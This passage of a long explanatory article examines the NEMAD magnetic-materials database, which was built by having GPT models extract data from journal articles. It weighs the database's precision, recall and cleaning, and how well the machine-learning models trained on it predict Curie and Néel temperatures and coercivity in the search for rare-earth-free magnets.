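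1 − (1 − C₁s₁)(1 − C₂s₂)(1 − C₃s₃)…

The program kept facts that scored at least 0.8. If a sentence resembles one pattern, with C = 0.8 and s = 0.9, its fact scores 0.72 and the program rejects it. If the sentence resembles two such patterns equally well, the fact scores 0.92 and enters the database.

Court and Cole checked 200 Snowball records and found that 82% were correct. But Snowball supplied only 1,350 of the 39,822 records, and 73% of a random sample from the whole database were correct.

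Many of the errors came from ambiguous terms. Physicists write Tc for both the Curie temperature and the temperature at which a superconductor loses superconductivity, and the program could not distinguish the two. Kelly and Cole had a similar problem with the "paramagnetic Curie temperature", a different quantity that can be negative. They deleted every record with a temperature below 0 K, but this does not remove positive paramagnetic Curie temperatures.

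"Curie temperature" can mean the temperature at which a material loses its ferromagnetism or the one at which it loses its electric polarisation. The most common inorganic compound in the 2018 database is bismuth ferrite, BiFeO3, with 920 records. From these, Court and Cole derived a Néel temperature of 644 K and a Curie temperature of 1,097 K, both in line with accepted values. However, bismuth ferrite loses its magnetic order at 644 K and its electric polarisation at 1,097 K. A correctly extracted Curie temperature can therefore mislead someone looking for magnets that withstand heat.

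### Extraction with language models

A language model can take its instructions in ordinary English, so nobody has to anticipate how each author will phrase a result. The New Hampshire team tried this first on a single journal. Zhang, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *GPTArticleExtractor*, downloaded 22,120 articles that the *Journal of Magnetism and Magnetic Materials* had published between 2000 and 2023. The publisher, Elsevier, supplies them in XML, a format that labels the title, abstract, sections and tables. Each article then went through these steps:

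1. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, receives the title and abstract and answers whether the article is a research study about materials. If the answer is no, the article drops out.
2. A program cuts the text into segments of 500 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so a segment has roughly 375 words.
3. The program converts every segment into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content. It does the same with each question the team wants to ask, for example which Curie or Néel temperatures the article discusses.
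4. A search tool finds the five segments whose vectors are closest to that of the question.
5. GPT-3.5 answers the question from those five segments. Separate questions cover temperatures, compounds, crystal structure and symmetry.
6. GPT-4, a more capable model, combines the answers with the title and abstract into one structured entry. Its instructions are to treat the title and abstract as the primary sources.

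"Closest" has a precise meaning here. If the question has the vector (q₁, q₂, …) and the segment has the vector (s₁, s₂, …), the distance between them is

√((q₁ − s₁)² + (q₂ − s₂)² + …)

Segments about the same subject as the question tend to have a small distance, even if they use different words.

Cost was one reason for this arrangement. At the prices that Zhang and colleagues quote, GPT-4 cost thirty times as much per token as GPT-3.5. Sending GPT-4 a whole article of 10,000 tokens would have cost 60 cents, and the full set at that length would have cost more than $13,000. Because the models received five segments with each question, they processed only 2,500 tokens of the article at a time, and GPT-3.5 did most of the processing.

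The extractor picked out 4,639 articles, and the team compared every resulting entry with its source. Of these entries, 44.5% had both a transition temperature and structural information, 20.4% had only a temperature, 15.5% had only a structure, 2.8% came from theoretical papers with calculated temperatures, and 16.8% were irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues give an accuracy of 83.2%, but this counts every relevant entry, including those from the theoretical papers, which they then discarded. The finished database had 2,035 entries.

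### From segments to whole articles

For NEMAD, Itani and colleagues widened the search from one journal to many. They searched journal websites for the words "ferromagnetic", "anti-ferromagnetic", "Curie" and "Néel", and compiled about 40,000 DOIs (permanent article identifiers). The team's conference poster, *Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD)* by Itani, Zhang and Zang, gives the number as more than 50,000, although it describes the same 26,706 entries. All the articles came from Elsevier, and a custom program converted their text and tables into plain text.

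At first the team kept the five-segment method, which had two weaknesses. If an article covered several materials, the segments sometimes left some out. The method also worked poorly on formulas that contain a variable, such as La1−xSrxMnO3, where x is the fraction of lanthanum replaced by strontium and its values are given elsewhere in the article.

When OpenAI released GPT-4o, the team stopped splitting articles into segments and gave the model each whole article except the introduction and references. This saved tokens and left out the introduction, where authors are most likely to quote other people's measurements. The model returned a list with one item for each chemical composition, which kept every temperature or coercivity with its sample. Itani and colleagues report that the output was more complete and more precise than before, but they give no figures for the improvement.

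The prompts were short. One begins, "Provide an exact chemical composition of the magnetic materials studied in the article", followed by a note that some formulas contain variable proportions and a request for any values the article mentions. The team also included one example of a finished entry in the prompt to keep the format consistent.

Reading tables was a clear advance, because Zhang and colleagues had found that their extractor lost data in tables and images. The 2024 version converted only text and tables, so it still missed data in images. This particularly affects permanent magnets, because authors usually present hysteresis loops as graphs, and the coercivity cannot enter the database unless they also report it in the text or a table.

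### What an entry contains

In the 2024 version, an entry has fifteen fields:

| Type of information | Fields |
|---|---|
| Material | chemical composition |
| Temperatures | Curie, Néel and Curie–Weiss temperature |
| Structure | crystal structure, lattice structure, lattice parameters, space group |
| Magnetic properties | coercivity, magnetisation, magnetic moment, remanence, susceptibility |
| Source | DOI, and whether the article is experimental |

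The Curie–Weiss temperature is the "paramagnetic Curie temperature" that Kelly and Cole had to filter out. Experimenters obtain it from measurements above the ordering temperature. Its size shows how strongly neighbouring moments interact, and its sign shows whether they tend to line up or oppose each other. The space group describes the crystal's symmetry, and the lattice parameters give the dimensions of its repeating unit. Few entries have a value in every field.

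NEMAD's fifteen fields include magnetisation and coercivity but not anisotropy. Itani and colleagues write that anyone studying permanent magnets needs to know all three, and they criticise earlier text-mined databases for lacking them. Without the anisotropy constant K1, a user cannot calculate the hardness parameter κ, which distinguishes Nd2Fe14B from iron.

A high measured coercivity is good evidence that a compound has high anisotropy, but a low one is ambiguous without details of the sample. None of the fifteen fields records grain size, processing or measurement temperature, so a user has to follow the DOI to the article to look for them. Coercivity values are also scarce. In *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys*, Mahata and Priefer (2026) found only 1,736 records with both a coercivity and a Curie temperature.

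The structural fields have gaps too. In the 2024 version, the team could assemble only 5,176 ferromagnetic entries with both a crystal system and a space group. NEMAD also lacks atomic positions, which researchers need to calculate a compound's properties from quantum mechanics. In *A New Workflow for Materials Discovery*, Schoener, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to add them from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a collection of structures measured with X-rays or neutrons. Matching the two databases by chemical formula alone gave 8,213 entries with a Curie temperature and 11,292 with a Néel temperature. Also requiring the same space group left 3,821 and 5,147, less than half in each case. Missing space groups probably account for many of the losses, and wrong ones for some.

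Structure matters because one formula can describe very different magnets. In an alloy of equal parts iron and nickel, for example, the atoms usually occupy their sites at random, and the alloy is magnetically soft. If the iron and nickel form alternating layers, the same composition has considerable anisotropy. An entry that gives only the formula does not distinguish the two.

### Entries and compounds

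By Potier's count, the current database has about two and a half times as many entries as the 2024 version. Part of the increase may come from a looser rule for inclusion. In 2024, the team kept a composition only if the article gave a transition temperature for it. Mahata and Priefer, who used the public database in 2026, say it includes any composition with at least one magnetic property or transition temperature. They also mention historical sources alongside scientific articles.

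The looser rule suits a search for permanent magnets, because a laboratory trying to raise the coercivity of a known compound has little reason to measure its Curie temperature again. But it means the number of Curie temperatures may have grown much less than the number of entries.

The number of distinct compounds is smaller than either total because several articles may report on the same compound, and each produces its own entry. For one of their models, Itani and colleagues combined the 2024 database with 11,389 non-magnetic materials, which gave 28,168 unique entries. Subtracting the non-magnetic materials leaves about 16,800 distinct magnetic compositions, or 63% of the database's 26,706 entries. The team's lists for predicting temperatures contain 11,923 ferromagnetic and 5,389 antiferromagnetic compounds.

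Even the count of distinct compositions overstates how many different compounds the database contains. If a laboratory replaces lanthanum with strontium in ten small steps, the database gains ten compositions, though a chemist would regard them as variations on one compound.

Compounds with high Curie temperatures are the most relevant to the search for new magnets, and they are not rare. About 22% of the ferromagnetic compounds in the 2024 version, or some 2,600, have a Curie temperature above 600 K, which is slightly higher than the 588 K of Nd2Fe14B. Some of them contain rare earths, and most probably lack the anisotropy needed for a permanent magnet.

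### How many entries are correct

To check the 2024 database, Itani and colleagues drew 200 records at random and compared them with the original articles. They report a precision of 0.97. Precision is the share of the extracted records that are correct:

precision = correct records / (correct records + wrong records)

If the figure refers to whole records, six of the 200 were wrong. With a sample of this size, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 94 to 99%, which would mean errors in between about 400 and 1,700 of the 26,706 entries. The check does not cover entries the team added later.

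The two ChemDataExtractor databases have precisions of 73% and 72%. These figures are not exactly comparable with NEMAD's, because each team checked its own database and may have applied different standards. Kelly and Cole counted a record as wrong if its compound, value or unit was wrong. Itani and colleagues give a single overall figure in their main text for entries with many more fields. Still, the drop in errors from over a quarter to a few per cent is too large for different standards alone to explain. Court and Cole gave the most likely reason in 2018, when they wrote that their program had difficulty connecting a temperature in one paragraph with a compound in another. A language model that receives the whole article can do this much more easily.

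Even correctly extracted entries can disagree, because papers can report different values for the same composition. Mahata and Priefer examined 164 compositions that appeared more than once in their selection from NEMAD. For the typical composition, the highest and lowest Curie temperatures were 42 K apart, and the highest coercivity was 4.2 times the lowest. In a few cases, the coercivities differed by several powers of ten. They list processing, sample form, measurement conditions and extraction errors as possible causes, but their data cannot separate these. An uncertainty of 42 K hardly matters for a compound with a Curie temperature of 900 K, but a factor of four in coercivity can determine whether a magnet resists demagnetization in a motor.

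Errors matter most in a search for extreme values. Someone who wants a high Curie temperature will sort the database and start at the top, where a misplaced decimal point or the electric transition of bismuth ferrite would appear. The share of wrong entries there could be well above the average of 3%. Every entry has a DOI, so checking the top hundred against their source articles is manageable.

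### What the extraction misses

Precision depends only on the records in the database and is unaffected by anything the program overlooked. A program that extracted one correct temperature from 40,000 articles and then stopped would have a precision of 1. The measure for missed data is recall:

recall = correct records / (correct records + missed records)

Measuring recall takes more work, because someone has to read whole articles and note every value the program should have found. Kelly and Cole did this with 230 articles, half from Elsevier and half from the Royal Society of Chemistry, and found that the program had extracted 61% of the temperatures.

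Improving precision often lowers recall, and vice versa. Kelly and Cole compared a newer version of Snowball, which takes minutes to set up, with hand-written patterns that they had refined over weeks on about 1,800 papers. Snowball's precision was 11% higher, but its recall was 14% lower. Court and Cole had deliberately favoured precision because they considered correct records more important than complete coverage.

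| Database | Articles | Records | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court and Cole, 2018 | 68,078 | 39,822 | 73% | 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 22,120 | 2,035 | every entry checked by hand | roughly half (estimate) |
| Itani and colleagues, 2024 version | about 40,000 | 26,706 | 97% | no figure in the main text |
| Kelly and Cole, 2025 | 108,181 | 56,037 | 72% | 61% |

The best evidence on how much data the New Hampshire team's work missed comes from its trial with a single journal. Zhang and colleagues randomly picked 100 of the roughly 17,500 articles that the extractor had passed over and found that 13 belonged in the database. At that rate, some 2,300 of the articles passed over probably qualified, against 2,035 entries in the finished database. This suggests that the extractor missed about half of the suitable articles, although the sample was so small that the true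 share could be anywhere from 40 to 64%. That is no better than ChemDataExtractor. GPT-4o should miss less because it has whole articles and tables to work from, but a precision of 0.97 does not show how much less.

Zhang and colleagues found that the missed information was often in long, complicated sentences, which the 500-token limit could cut in two, or in tables and images. During the manual check, they also had to discard many entries from articles published before about 2012. The trial left out articles from before 2000 because they often exist only as PDF files. Some of the best-known rare-earth-free magnets, such as manganese–bismuth and manganese–aluminium, date from well before then. The historical sources that Mahata and Priefer mention may have filled part of the pre-2000 gap.

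The choice of publisher also affects what the database contains. About 65% of the entries in the 2024 version are ferromagnets and 33% are antiferromagnets. Itani and colleagues suspect that antiferromagnets are underrepresented because many are oxides, and physicists often publish oxide research in non-Elsevier journals, such as those of the American Physical Society.

The two ChemDataExtractor databases illustrate how incomplete such collections can be. Both teams searched for the same two temperatures, but the 2018 database contains 17,097 distinct compounds, the 2025 database contains 18,819, and only 3,740 appear in both. Four fifths of the compounds in the newer database were therefore not in the older one. Differences in publishers and in the spelling of the same compound explain some of this mismatch. A compound's absence from a text-mined database is thus weak evidence that nobody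 has measured it.

### Cleaning the data

Researchers have to prepare NEMAD's entries before using them. Burganova, Piyanzina and colleagues (2026) describe this preparation in *Indirect prediction and screening of frustrated magnetic materials using machine learning*. They needed Néel and Curie–Weiss temperatures to search for frustrated magnets, in which competing interactions keep the magnetic moments from settling into a simple order.

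Burganova and colleagues started from more than 33,000 records with 19 features, apparently from a NEMAD release between the 2024 and 2025 versions. Many entries in the composition field contained comments as well as a formula, such as how the sample was made, its particle size or its isotopes. They removed the comments and ran the formulas through a program that checks whether they make chemical sense. They then averaged repeated measurements of the same compound, and deleted inconsistent records and compositions with conflicting values. This left 3,942 compounds for the Néel temperature and 2,378 for the Curie–Weiss temperature.

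Most of the reduction from 33,000 records came from excluding those without a Néel temperature, which ordinary ferromagnets don't have, rather than from removing errors. Only about 36% of the entries in the 2024 version had one. At that rate, about 12,000 of the 33,000 records would have been relevant, many of them repeats. A fairer comparison is with the 5,389 antiferromagnetic compounds that Itani and colleagues counted in the smaller 2024 version. Burganova and colleagues kept 27% fewer, although they had more records to choose from. This difference roughly indicates how much data a strict user gives up. It overstates the number of mistakes, because careful laboratories can also obtain conflicting values.

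About 39% of the compounds that still had a Néel temperature after cleaning contain no rare earths. These compounds are antiferromagnets, so their magnetic moments cancel and they cannot serve as permanent magnets. Someone looking for permanent magnets could clean the Curie temperatures in the same way, but not the coercivities. If one sample of a compound has a coercivity of 0.1 T and another has 1 T, the average describes neither sample, and the higher value shows what coercivity the compound can reach.

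## Statistical prediction: what models trained on NEMAD can and cannot tell

NEMAD contains only compounds that somebody has already measured. To search for new magnets, researchers use statistical models to estimate the properties of untested compounds. They give a program thousands of chemical formulas with their measured Curie temperatures, and the program fits a rule that reproduces those temperatures as closely as possible. It can then use the rule to estimate the Curie temperature of an untested compound in a fraction of a second.

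Itani and colleagues trained models to classify compounds as ferromagnetic, antiferromagnetic or non-magnetic, and to predict the Curie temperatures of ferromagnets and the Néel temperatures of antiferromagnets. None of the models predicts anisotropy, because NEMAD has no data field for it.

### Turning a formula into numbers

The team first had to convert every formula into a list of numbers, which statisticians call features. The first 84 features are the fractions of the 84 elements that occur in the 2024 version of the database. The fraction of element i is

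pᵢ = nᵢ/N

where nᵢ is the number of its atoms in the formula and N is the total number of atoms. Take Co2MnSi, a Heusler compound (one of a family of ordered alloys, most of them cubic). It has four atoms in its formula, so cobalt has a fraction of 0.5, manganese 0.25 and silicon 0.25. The other 81 fractions are zero.

With these fractions alone, cobalt and nickel would be two unrelated columns of numbers, even though they are similar elements and neighbours in the periodic table. The team therefore added averages of atomic properties: atomic number, atomic weight, electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons), magnetic moment and position in the periodic table. They calculated each average by multiplying each element's value by its fraction and adding the results.

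Two more features describe how evenly a formula divides its atoms among the elements:

L2 norm = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A pure element has an L2 norm of 1 and an entropy of 0. The more elements a compound has, and the more equal their amounts, the lower the norm and the higher the entropy. A compound of three elements in equal parts has a norm of 0.58 and an entropy of 1.10. Iron, cobalt and nickel tend to raise the Curie temperature, and their combined fraction is one of the last two features. The other is the combined fraction of rare earths.

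| Feature of Co2MnSi | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average atomic number | 0.5 × 27 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.25 × 14 | 23.25 |
| L2 norm | √(0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) | 0.61 |
| Entropy | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.25 ln 0.25) | 1.04 |
| Iron, cobalt and nickel | 0 + 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 |
| Rare earths | none | 0 |

Anyone can calculate all these numbers from the formula and a table of the elements. They contain no information about how the atoms are arranged or how the sample was made.

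### Forests and boosted trees

Most of the models are built from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the iron fraction is above 0.4. Each question divides the training compounds into two groups, and the program chooses the question that makes the temperatures within each group as similar as possible. It then divides those groups in the same way. The prediction for a new compound is the average temperature of the training compounds in the group where it ends up.

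A single decision tree fits the noise in its training data too closely. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, 1,000 in the team's Curie-temperature model. The program grows each tree from a different random sample of the compounds and considers only a random selection of features at each question. The trees therefore make different errors, which partly cancel when averaged. Because every prediction is an average of measured values, a forest cannot predict a temperature above the highest one in its training data.

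In a boosted model, each new tree predicts the errors that remain after the previous trees, and the program adds a small part of that prediction to the running estimate. The team's boosted model, built with XGBoost software, has 500 trees and adds 8% of each correction. If the running estimate for a compound is 400 K and the measured value is 900 K, a tree that predicts the whole 500 K error raises the estimate by only 40 K, so no single tree has much influence.

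The team also averaged the output of 30 neural networks. Predictions from the three methods can differ considerably. For Co2MnSi, the 2024 random forest predicted a Curie temperature of 662 K, the neural networks 823 K and the boosted trees 991 K.

### Measuring the error

To test a model, researchers keep some of the compounds out of the training data and compare the predictions for them with the measured values. They usually report two figures. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between prediction and measurement. R² is the share of the variation in the measured values that the model accounts for:

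R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average measured value)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the average has an R² of 0.

For the same prediction errors, R² is higher when the test compounds' Curie temperatures are more widely spread. Suppose three compounds have measured Curie temperatures of 300, 600 and 900 K, and a model is off by 50, 0 and 100 K. The mean absolute error is 50 K, and R² is 1 − 12,500/180,000, or 0.93. If the measured temperatures are 500, 600 and 700 K and the errors stay the same, R² falls to 0.38.

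About half of the 11,923 ferromagnetic compounds in the 2024 version have Curie temperatures below 300 K, which rules them out for a motor. All three models underestimated the Curie temperatures of compounds above 500 K, where there were fewer examples. Itani and colleagues therefore deleted some of the compounds below 300 K at random, leaving 8,249 compounds in total. This raised the share above 600 K from 22% to about 32%.

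After this balancing, the R² of the boosted trees rose from 0.80 to 0.86 and their average error fell from 66 to 62 K. The random forest's R² rose from 0.80 to 0.83, but its average error increased from 70 to 72 K. The test compounds came from the balanced data too, so their temperatures were more widely spread than before. This wider spread accounts for some of the gain in R², and probably for nearly all of it in the random forest.

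### The scores of the 2025 version

Itani and colleagues report that their classification model, trained on the 67,573-entry database, puts 90% of compounds in the right category. Their model for Curie temperature has an R² of 0.87 and a mean absolute error of 56 K, and their model for Néel temperature has an R² of 0.83 and a mean absolute error of 38 K.

The best models of 2024 had errors of 62 K for the Curie temperature and 32 K for the Néel temperature, and their classification accuracy was already 90%. The database then grew to two and a half times its size, yet one error fell by 6 K and the other rose by 6 K. The test compounds also changed, so these differences do not measure progress exactly, but they suggest that a shortage of entries is no longer the main limit on the models' accuracy.

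Average errors hide some large misses. In the 2024 test of the boosted trees, 63% of the predicted Curie temperatures were within 50 K of the measured value. Since the average error was 62 K, the other 37% must have been off by more than 80 K on average.

The classification accuracy also varies by category. In the 2024 test, the model recognised 96% of the non-magnetic materials, 90% of the ferromagnets and 76% of the antiferromagnets. The non-magnetic materials came from the Materials Project, a database of mostly calculated properties, and many are probably easy to recognise because they contain no magnetic element. One in ten of the compounds the model labelled ferromagnetic belonged in another category, and this error rate is more relevant to a search for permanent magnets.

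### Adding the crystal structure

Schoener and colleagues trained models on the NEMAD entries they had matched to measured crystal structures, so the models were given atomic positions as well as the formula.

They used a graph neural network, which represents a crystal as a set of points and links. Each point is an atom with a list of numbers for its chemical properties, and each link joins two neighbouring atoms and records the distance between them. The network updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours, and repeats this three times, so that they come to describe the atom's surroundings. It then averages these numbers over all the atoms and calculates a temperature from the result.

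| Data used for training | Curie temperature error | Néel temperature error | Correct categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEMAD without structures | 56 K | 38 K | 90% |
| Structures matched by formula | 44.7 K | 28.9 K | 93% |
| Structures matched by formula and space group | 37.3 K | 22.6 K | 95% |

In transfer learning, a network starts with parameters already fitted to another, larger dataset. Here, the network had first been trained to predict formation energy, the energy difference between a compound and its separate elements. When structures were matched by formula alone, transfer learning lowered the Néel temperature error from 28.9 to 25.6 K. With the stricter matching, the error fell only from 22.6 to 22.0 K.

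The three rows of the table describe tests on different compounds. The figures in the first row are the New Hampshire team's own and include compounds without a matching structure. The last row covers only entries that matched a structure in both formula and space group. These compounds may be easier to predict, because a crystal with a well-determined structure is often a well-studied one with a simple formula. Separating this effect from the effect of using structural data would require testing a formula-only model on the same entries, which Schoener and colleagues do not report doing.

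Other attempts to add structural information have had less effect. Itani and colleagues added the crystal system and space group to their 2024 model as two numbers. The average error fell from 62 to 52 K, but R² stayed at 0.86, which suggests that the 5,176 compounds with this information had a narrower range of temperatures. Burganova and colleagues, who predicted Néel and Curie–Weiss temperatures from their cleaned version of NEMAD, found no measurable gain from symmetry or more detailed structural features. They went back to using the formula alone, and their best result was an R² of 0.83 for the Néel temperatures of oxides containing rare earths.

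The graph network may have done better because it uses complete atomic positions, while a space group describes only the crystal's symmetry. Cleaner data could also have lowered the error, since NEMAD's structural fields contain gaps and mistakes, and the matching removed many of the doubtful cases.

Schoener and colleagues also tested the Néel temperature models on MAGNDATA, a database of magnetic structures compiled by hand. The median error was similar to that in the original test, which is encouraging, but large errors hardly affect the median, and some of these well-known compounds may also have been in the training data. The networks with transfer learning did slightly worse on MAGNDATA than those without it.

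### Repeated compositions

Many compounds appear in NEMAD several times. If a researcher splits the records at random, one measurement of a compound can end up in the training data and another in the test data. The model then only has to reproduce a value it was fitted to. Such a test gives little evidence of how well the model predicts unmeasured compounds, which are the ones that matter in a search.

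Statisticians call this division a random split. A grouped split puts all records of a given composition in either the training set or the test set. Mahata and Priefer compared the two in their search for soft magnetic alloys without rare earths, using the 1,736 records with both a Curie temperature and a coercivity.

For the grouped test, they held out a fifth of the compositions and used the rest to compare nine models, each combining one of three feature sets with one of three tree-based methods. They tested the best model once on the held-out compositions, and repeated the whole procedure twenty times with different splits.

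The models predicted the logarithm of the coercivity because the measured values run from about a millionth of a tesla to 9 teslas. An error in the logarithm corresponds to a factor in the coercivity, so the table gives errors as factors.

| Method | Curie temperature: R² | Curie temperature: error | Coercivity: R² (logarithm) | Coercivity: typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, random split | 0.71 | 93 K | 0.65 | 3.3 |
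| Model, grouped split (average of 20) | 0.60 | 114 K | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Predicting the average every time | about 0 | 231 K | about 0 | 11 |

In the random split, 150 of the 343 test records shared a composition with a training record. If the model's average error on the other 193 was 114 K, as in the grouped test, its average error on the 150 repeats must have been about 66 K to give the overall average of 93 K. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how repeated compositions can make a model look more accurate than it is on new compounds.

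The size of the drop is uncertain because the random score comes from a single split and the twenty grouped scores range from 0.47 to 0.74. A lucky grouped split could have matched the random score. One further grouped split gave an R² of 0.33, partly because its test compounds happened to have similar Curie temperatures. Even so, the grouped model's error is half that of always predicting the average, so a formula does contain information about the Curie temperature.

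### Do these results refute the original scores?

Mahata and Priefer's model had an error of 114 K when they grouped the compositions and 93 K with a random split, against 56 K for the New Hampshire team's model. Most of the difference between 56 and 114 K therefore arose before the grouping. Mahata and Priefer had far fewer records, and a model with less data usually makes larger errors. They also used compounds with a published coercivity, which are not a representative sample of the database, so their results don't show that the New Hampshire team's R² of 0.87 is really 0.60.

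Itani and colleagues' 2024 lists for temperature prediction contained each composition only once. A random split therefore could not put the same composition in both the training and test sets, unless its formula was written in two ways. If the team prepared the 2025 data in the same way, exact repeats can explain little of the high 2025 score.

Near repeats are harder to rule out. If a laboratory varies one compound in ten small steps, the ten versions have similar temperatures, but even a grouped split can put five in training and five in testing. Mahata and Priefer acknowledge this limit of their test and cite work by Meredig and colleagues on the critical temperatures of superconductors. In that work, R² fell from 0.87 under random testing to 0.30 when the researchers held out whole families of related compounds.

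The same problem may affect the results with crystal structures. Schoener and colleagues split their data into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, but they do not mention grouping by composition. Several measured structures can also match one NEMAD entry. If structures of the same compound were in both the training and test sets, that repetition would partly explain the low errors of 37.3 and 22.6 K.

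An outside test gives a better idea of how well models trained on the full database perform. In *Explainable AI for Curie Temperature Prediction in Magnetic Materials*, Ajaib, Nasir and Rehman (2025) trained an Extra Trees model on the 2024 version of NEMAD. Extra Trees is a variant of the random forest that chooses the dividing points at random and grows each tree from all the data. On test compounds from NEMAD, the model reached an R² of 0.87 with an average error of just over 50 K, about the same as the New Hampshire team's model. On a separate collection of Curie temperatures, R² fell to 0.71 and the error rose to 91 K. The error on new compounds could be larger still, since the two collections probably share some compounds.

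The two studies use different data and methods, but both found errors of roughly 90 to 115 K on data less like the training data. For an untested compound, an error in that range is probably more realistic than 56 K.

### Where the models do worse

Accuracy also depends on the chemistry. Ajaib and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the compounds into four groups by similarity of features and fitted a separate model to each group.

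| Main compounds in the group | Number | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and cobalt compounds, many with rare earths | 4,744 | 0.80 | 87 K |
| Manganese and nickel alloys, including Heusler-like ones | 2,730 | 0.73 | 89 K |
| Oxides, many with manganese and lanthanum | 4,826 | 0.58 | 100 K |
| Compounds rich in carbon and phosphorus | 760 | 0.38 | 139 K |

All four errors are well above that of the overall model, perhaps because each separate model was trained on fewer compounds. In oxides, the magnetic atoms interact through the oxygen between them, and the strength of the interaction depends on distances and angles that a formula does not contain. The last group is small and varied. It includes the kinds of iron and cobalt compounds that other researchers are searching for rare-earth-free magnets, so the models are least reliable where good predictions would be especially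 useful.

Errors in the data also limit these models. Orang, Alaei and Oganov (2025), in *Predicting the Curie Temperature of Magnetic Materials with Machine Learning*, compared training on Court and Cole's text-mined database with training on only 2,504 Curie temperatures that they had checked by hand. Mahata and Priefer report that R² was 0.66 with the uncurated data, 0.87 with the checked data and 0.91 when a graph network supplied the features. The smaller set gave much better results, but some of the gain may come from its cleaner test data, because wrong values in a test set lower the score of even a perfect model.

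Disagreement between repeated measurements also limits how accurate a prediction can be. In Mahata and Priefer's selection, the Curie temperatures reported for a single formula typically differ by 42 K, so even a prediction midway between the highest and lowest values would miss both by about 21 K.

### How far to trust a single prediction

An average error gives little information about any one compound, so Mahata and Priefer also calculated a range for each prediction. They measured the size of the errors on compositions they had kept out of training and found the number that 90% of the errors stayed below. Adding this number to a prediction and subtracting it from the prediction gives a range that should contain the true value about 90% of the time. In their twenty grouped tests, the ranges contained the measured value 91% of the time for both properties.

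The range for the Curie temperature is 277 K either way. A compound would need a predicted Curie temperature of about 865 K for the bottom of its range to reach 588 K, the Curie temperature of Nd2Fe14B. This is a high threshold, but some iron and cobalt compounds can meet it. Such a model can therefore identify compounds likely to stay magnetic in a hot motor.

For coercivity, the range is a factor of about 16 either way. If the model predicts 0.5 T, the true value could be anywhere from 0.03 T, which is useless in a motor, to 8 T, which is more than the anisotropy field of Nd2Fe14B. A carmaker might want to be reasonably sure of a coercivity above 0.6 T, roughly the opposing field that the two commercial grades discussed earlier can withstand at 180 °C. The model would then have to predict nearly 10 T, which is higher than any coercivity in its training data, so it cannot identify a promising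 permanent magnet with this confidence.

The model is more useful for finding soft magnets, its intended purpose, but even there, taking the prediction ranges into account removed most of the candidates. Mahata and Priefer generated 20,000 alloys of iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese, aluminium and silicon, and looked for a Curie temperature above 1,000 K and a coercivity below 100 oersted (0.01 T). Eleven alloys met both conditions on the predicted values alone, but none met them across the full prediction ranges. When they lowered the temperature threshold to 600 K and excluded alloys too different from the training data, 127 remained. The top-ranked alloy, with 47% iron and 24% cobalt, has a predicted Curie temperature of 940 K, with a range that starts at 663 K.

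Even these ranges may be too narrow for new alloys. The typical generated alloy differed from the nearest training composition in about 18% of its atoms, compared with 3% for the compositions the researchers used to set the ranges. Mahata and Priefer did not make or measure any of the 127. They simulated some simpler iron–cobalt crystals, which stayed magnetic to high temperatures, but this result supports using iron and cobalt in general more than it supports any particular alloy.

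### What the models pick up on

One way to measure how much a feature influences a model's predictions is to shuffle its values among the test compounds and see how far R² falls. For the Curie temperature, Mahata and Priefer found that the iron fraction mattered most. Ajaib and colleagues, who used a different method, found that the average magnetic moment of the elements and the fractions of iron and cobalt ranked high. These results agree with physics, since iron and cobalt atoms couple strongly. A search for the highest predicted Curie temperatures will therefore mostly turn up compounds rich in iron and cobalt, many of which have little anisotropy.

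The coercivity model relies heavily on the fractions of samarium, neodymium, phosphorus and boron. Samarium and neodymium occur in rare-earth permanent magnets, which have high coercivities. Phosphorus and boron are common in glassy and very fine-grained iron alloys, which have low coercivities, though boron is also in Nd2Fe14B. Mahata and Priefer conclude that the model partly identifies families of materials and has not captured how magnetisation reverses. This is a serious weakness in a search for permanent magnets without rare earths, because the model associates high coercivity with elements the search excludes and has few examples of compounds that achieve it without them.

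Adding more features derived from the formula helps little. Statistics about the elements' properties raised the R² for Curie temperature from 0.60 to 0.63 but lowered it for coercivity from 0.59 to 0.57. The models still lack information about grain size, defects and heat treatment. Studies that cover a narrower range of chemistry or include processing have reported better scores. Mahata and Priefer cite an R² of 0.76 for the coercivity of iron-based soft magnets in a study that included heat treatment, and 0.94 in another that covered only alloys of iron, silicon and aluminium. The second study split its 122 records at random and tested on fewer than twenty of them.

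### One formula, two magnets

Formula-only models cannot distinguish between different structures with the same composition, and more data would not solve this problem. For example, an alloy of equal parts iron and nickel has random and layered forms that differ greatly in anisotropy. Both forms have an iron fraction of 0.5, a nickel fraction of 0.5, an average atomic number of 27, an L2 norm of 0.71 and an entropy of 0.69. Because all their features are identical, every formula-only model predicts the same value for both forms, whatever the property.

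If the training data include both forms, the model will predict a value between them, which may be wrong for both. If the data include only the common, random form, the model will predict a soft magnet, and a search for hard magnets will miss the layered form. This problem particularly affects the search for rare-earth-free magnets, because without neodymium the anisotropy has to come largely from the arrangement of the atoms.

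A graph network can distinguish the two forms because their atoms have different neighbours. But to predict their anisotropy, it would have to be trained on compounds with a known structure and a measured or calculated anisotropy, and NEMAD lacks such data.

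## Screening for unknown magnets: what the 25 candidates are

The 25 compounds are candidates that the New Hampshire team's statistical models predict will have high Curie temperatures. The team did not make or measure them, although Potier writes in the university's press release that NEMAD includes "25 previously unrecognized compounds that remain magnetic even at high temperatures".

### How the team drew up the list

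Itani and colleagues applied their models to the Materials Project, which includes some compounds that exist only on paper as well as ones that chemists have made. The 2024 version of their paper describes these steps:

1. Download the compounds that the Materials Project labels as magnetic, with their composition, type of magnetic order and stability.
2. Remove every compound that is already in NEMAD.
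3. Run the classification model on the rest, and keep a compound only if the model and the Materials Project agree on its type. This left 602 ferromagnets and 237 antiferromagnets.
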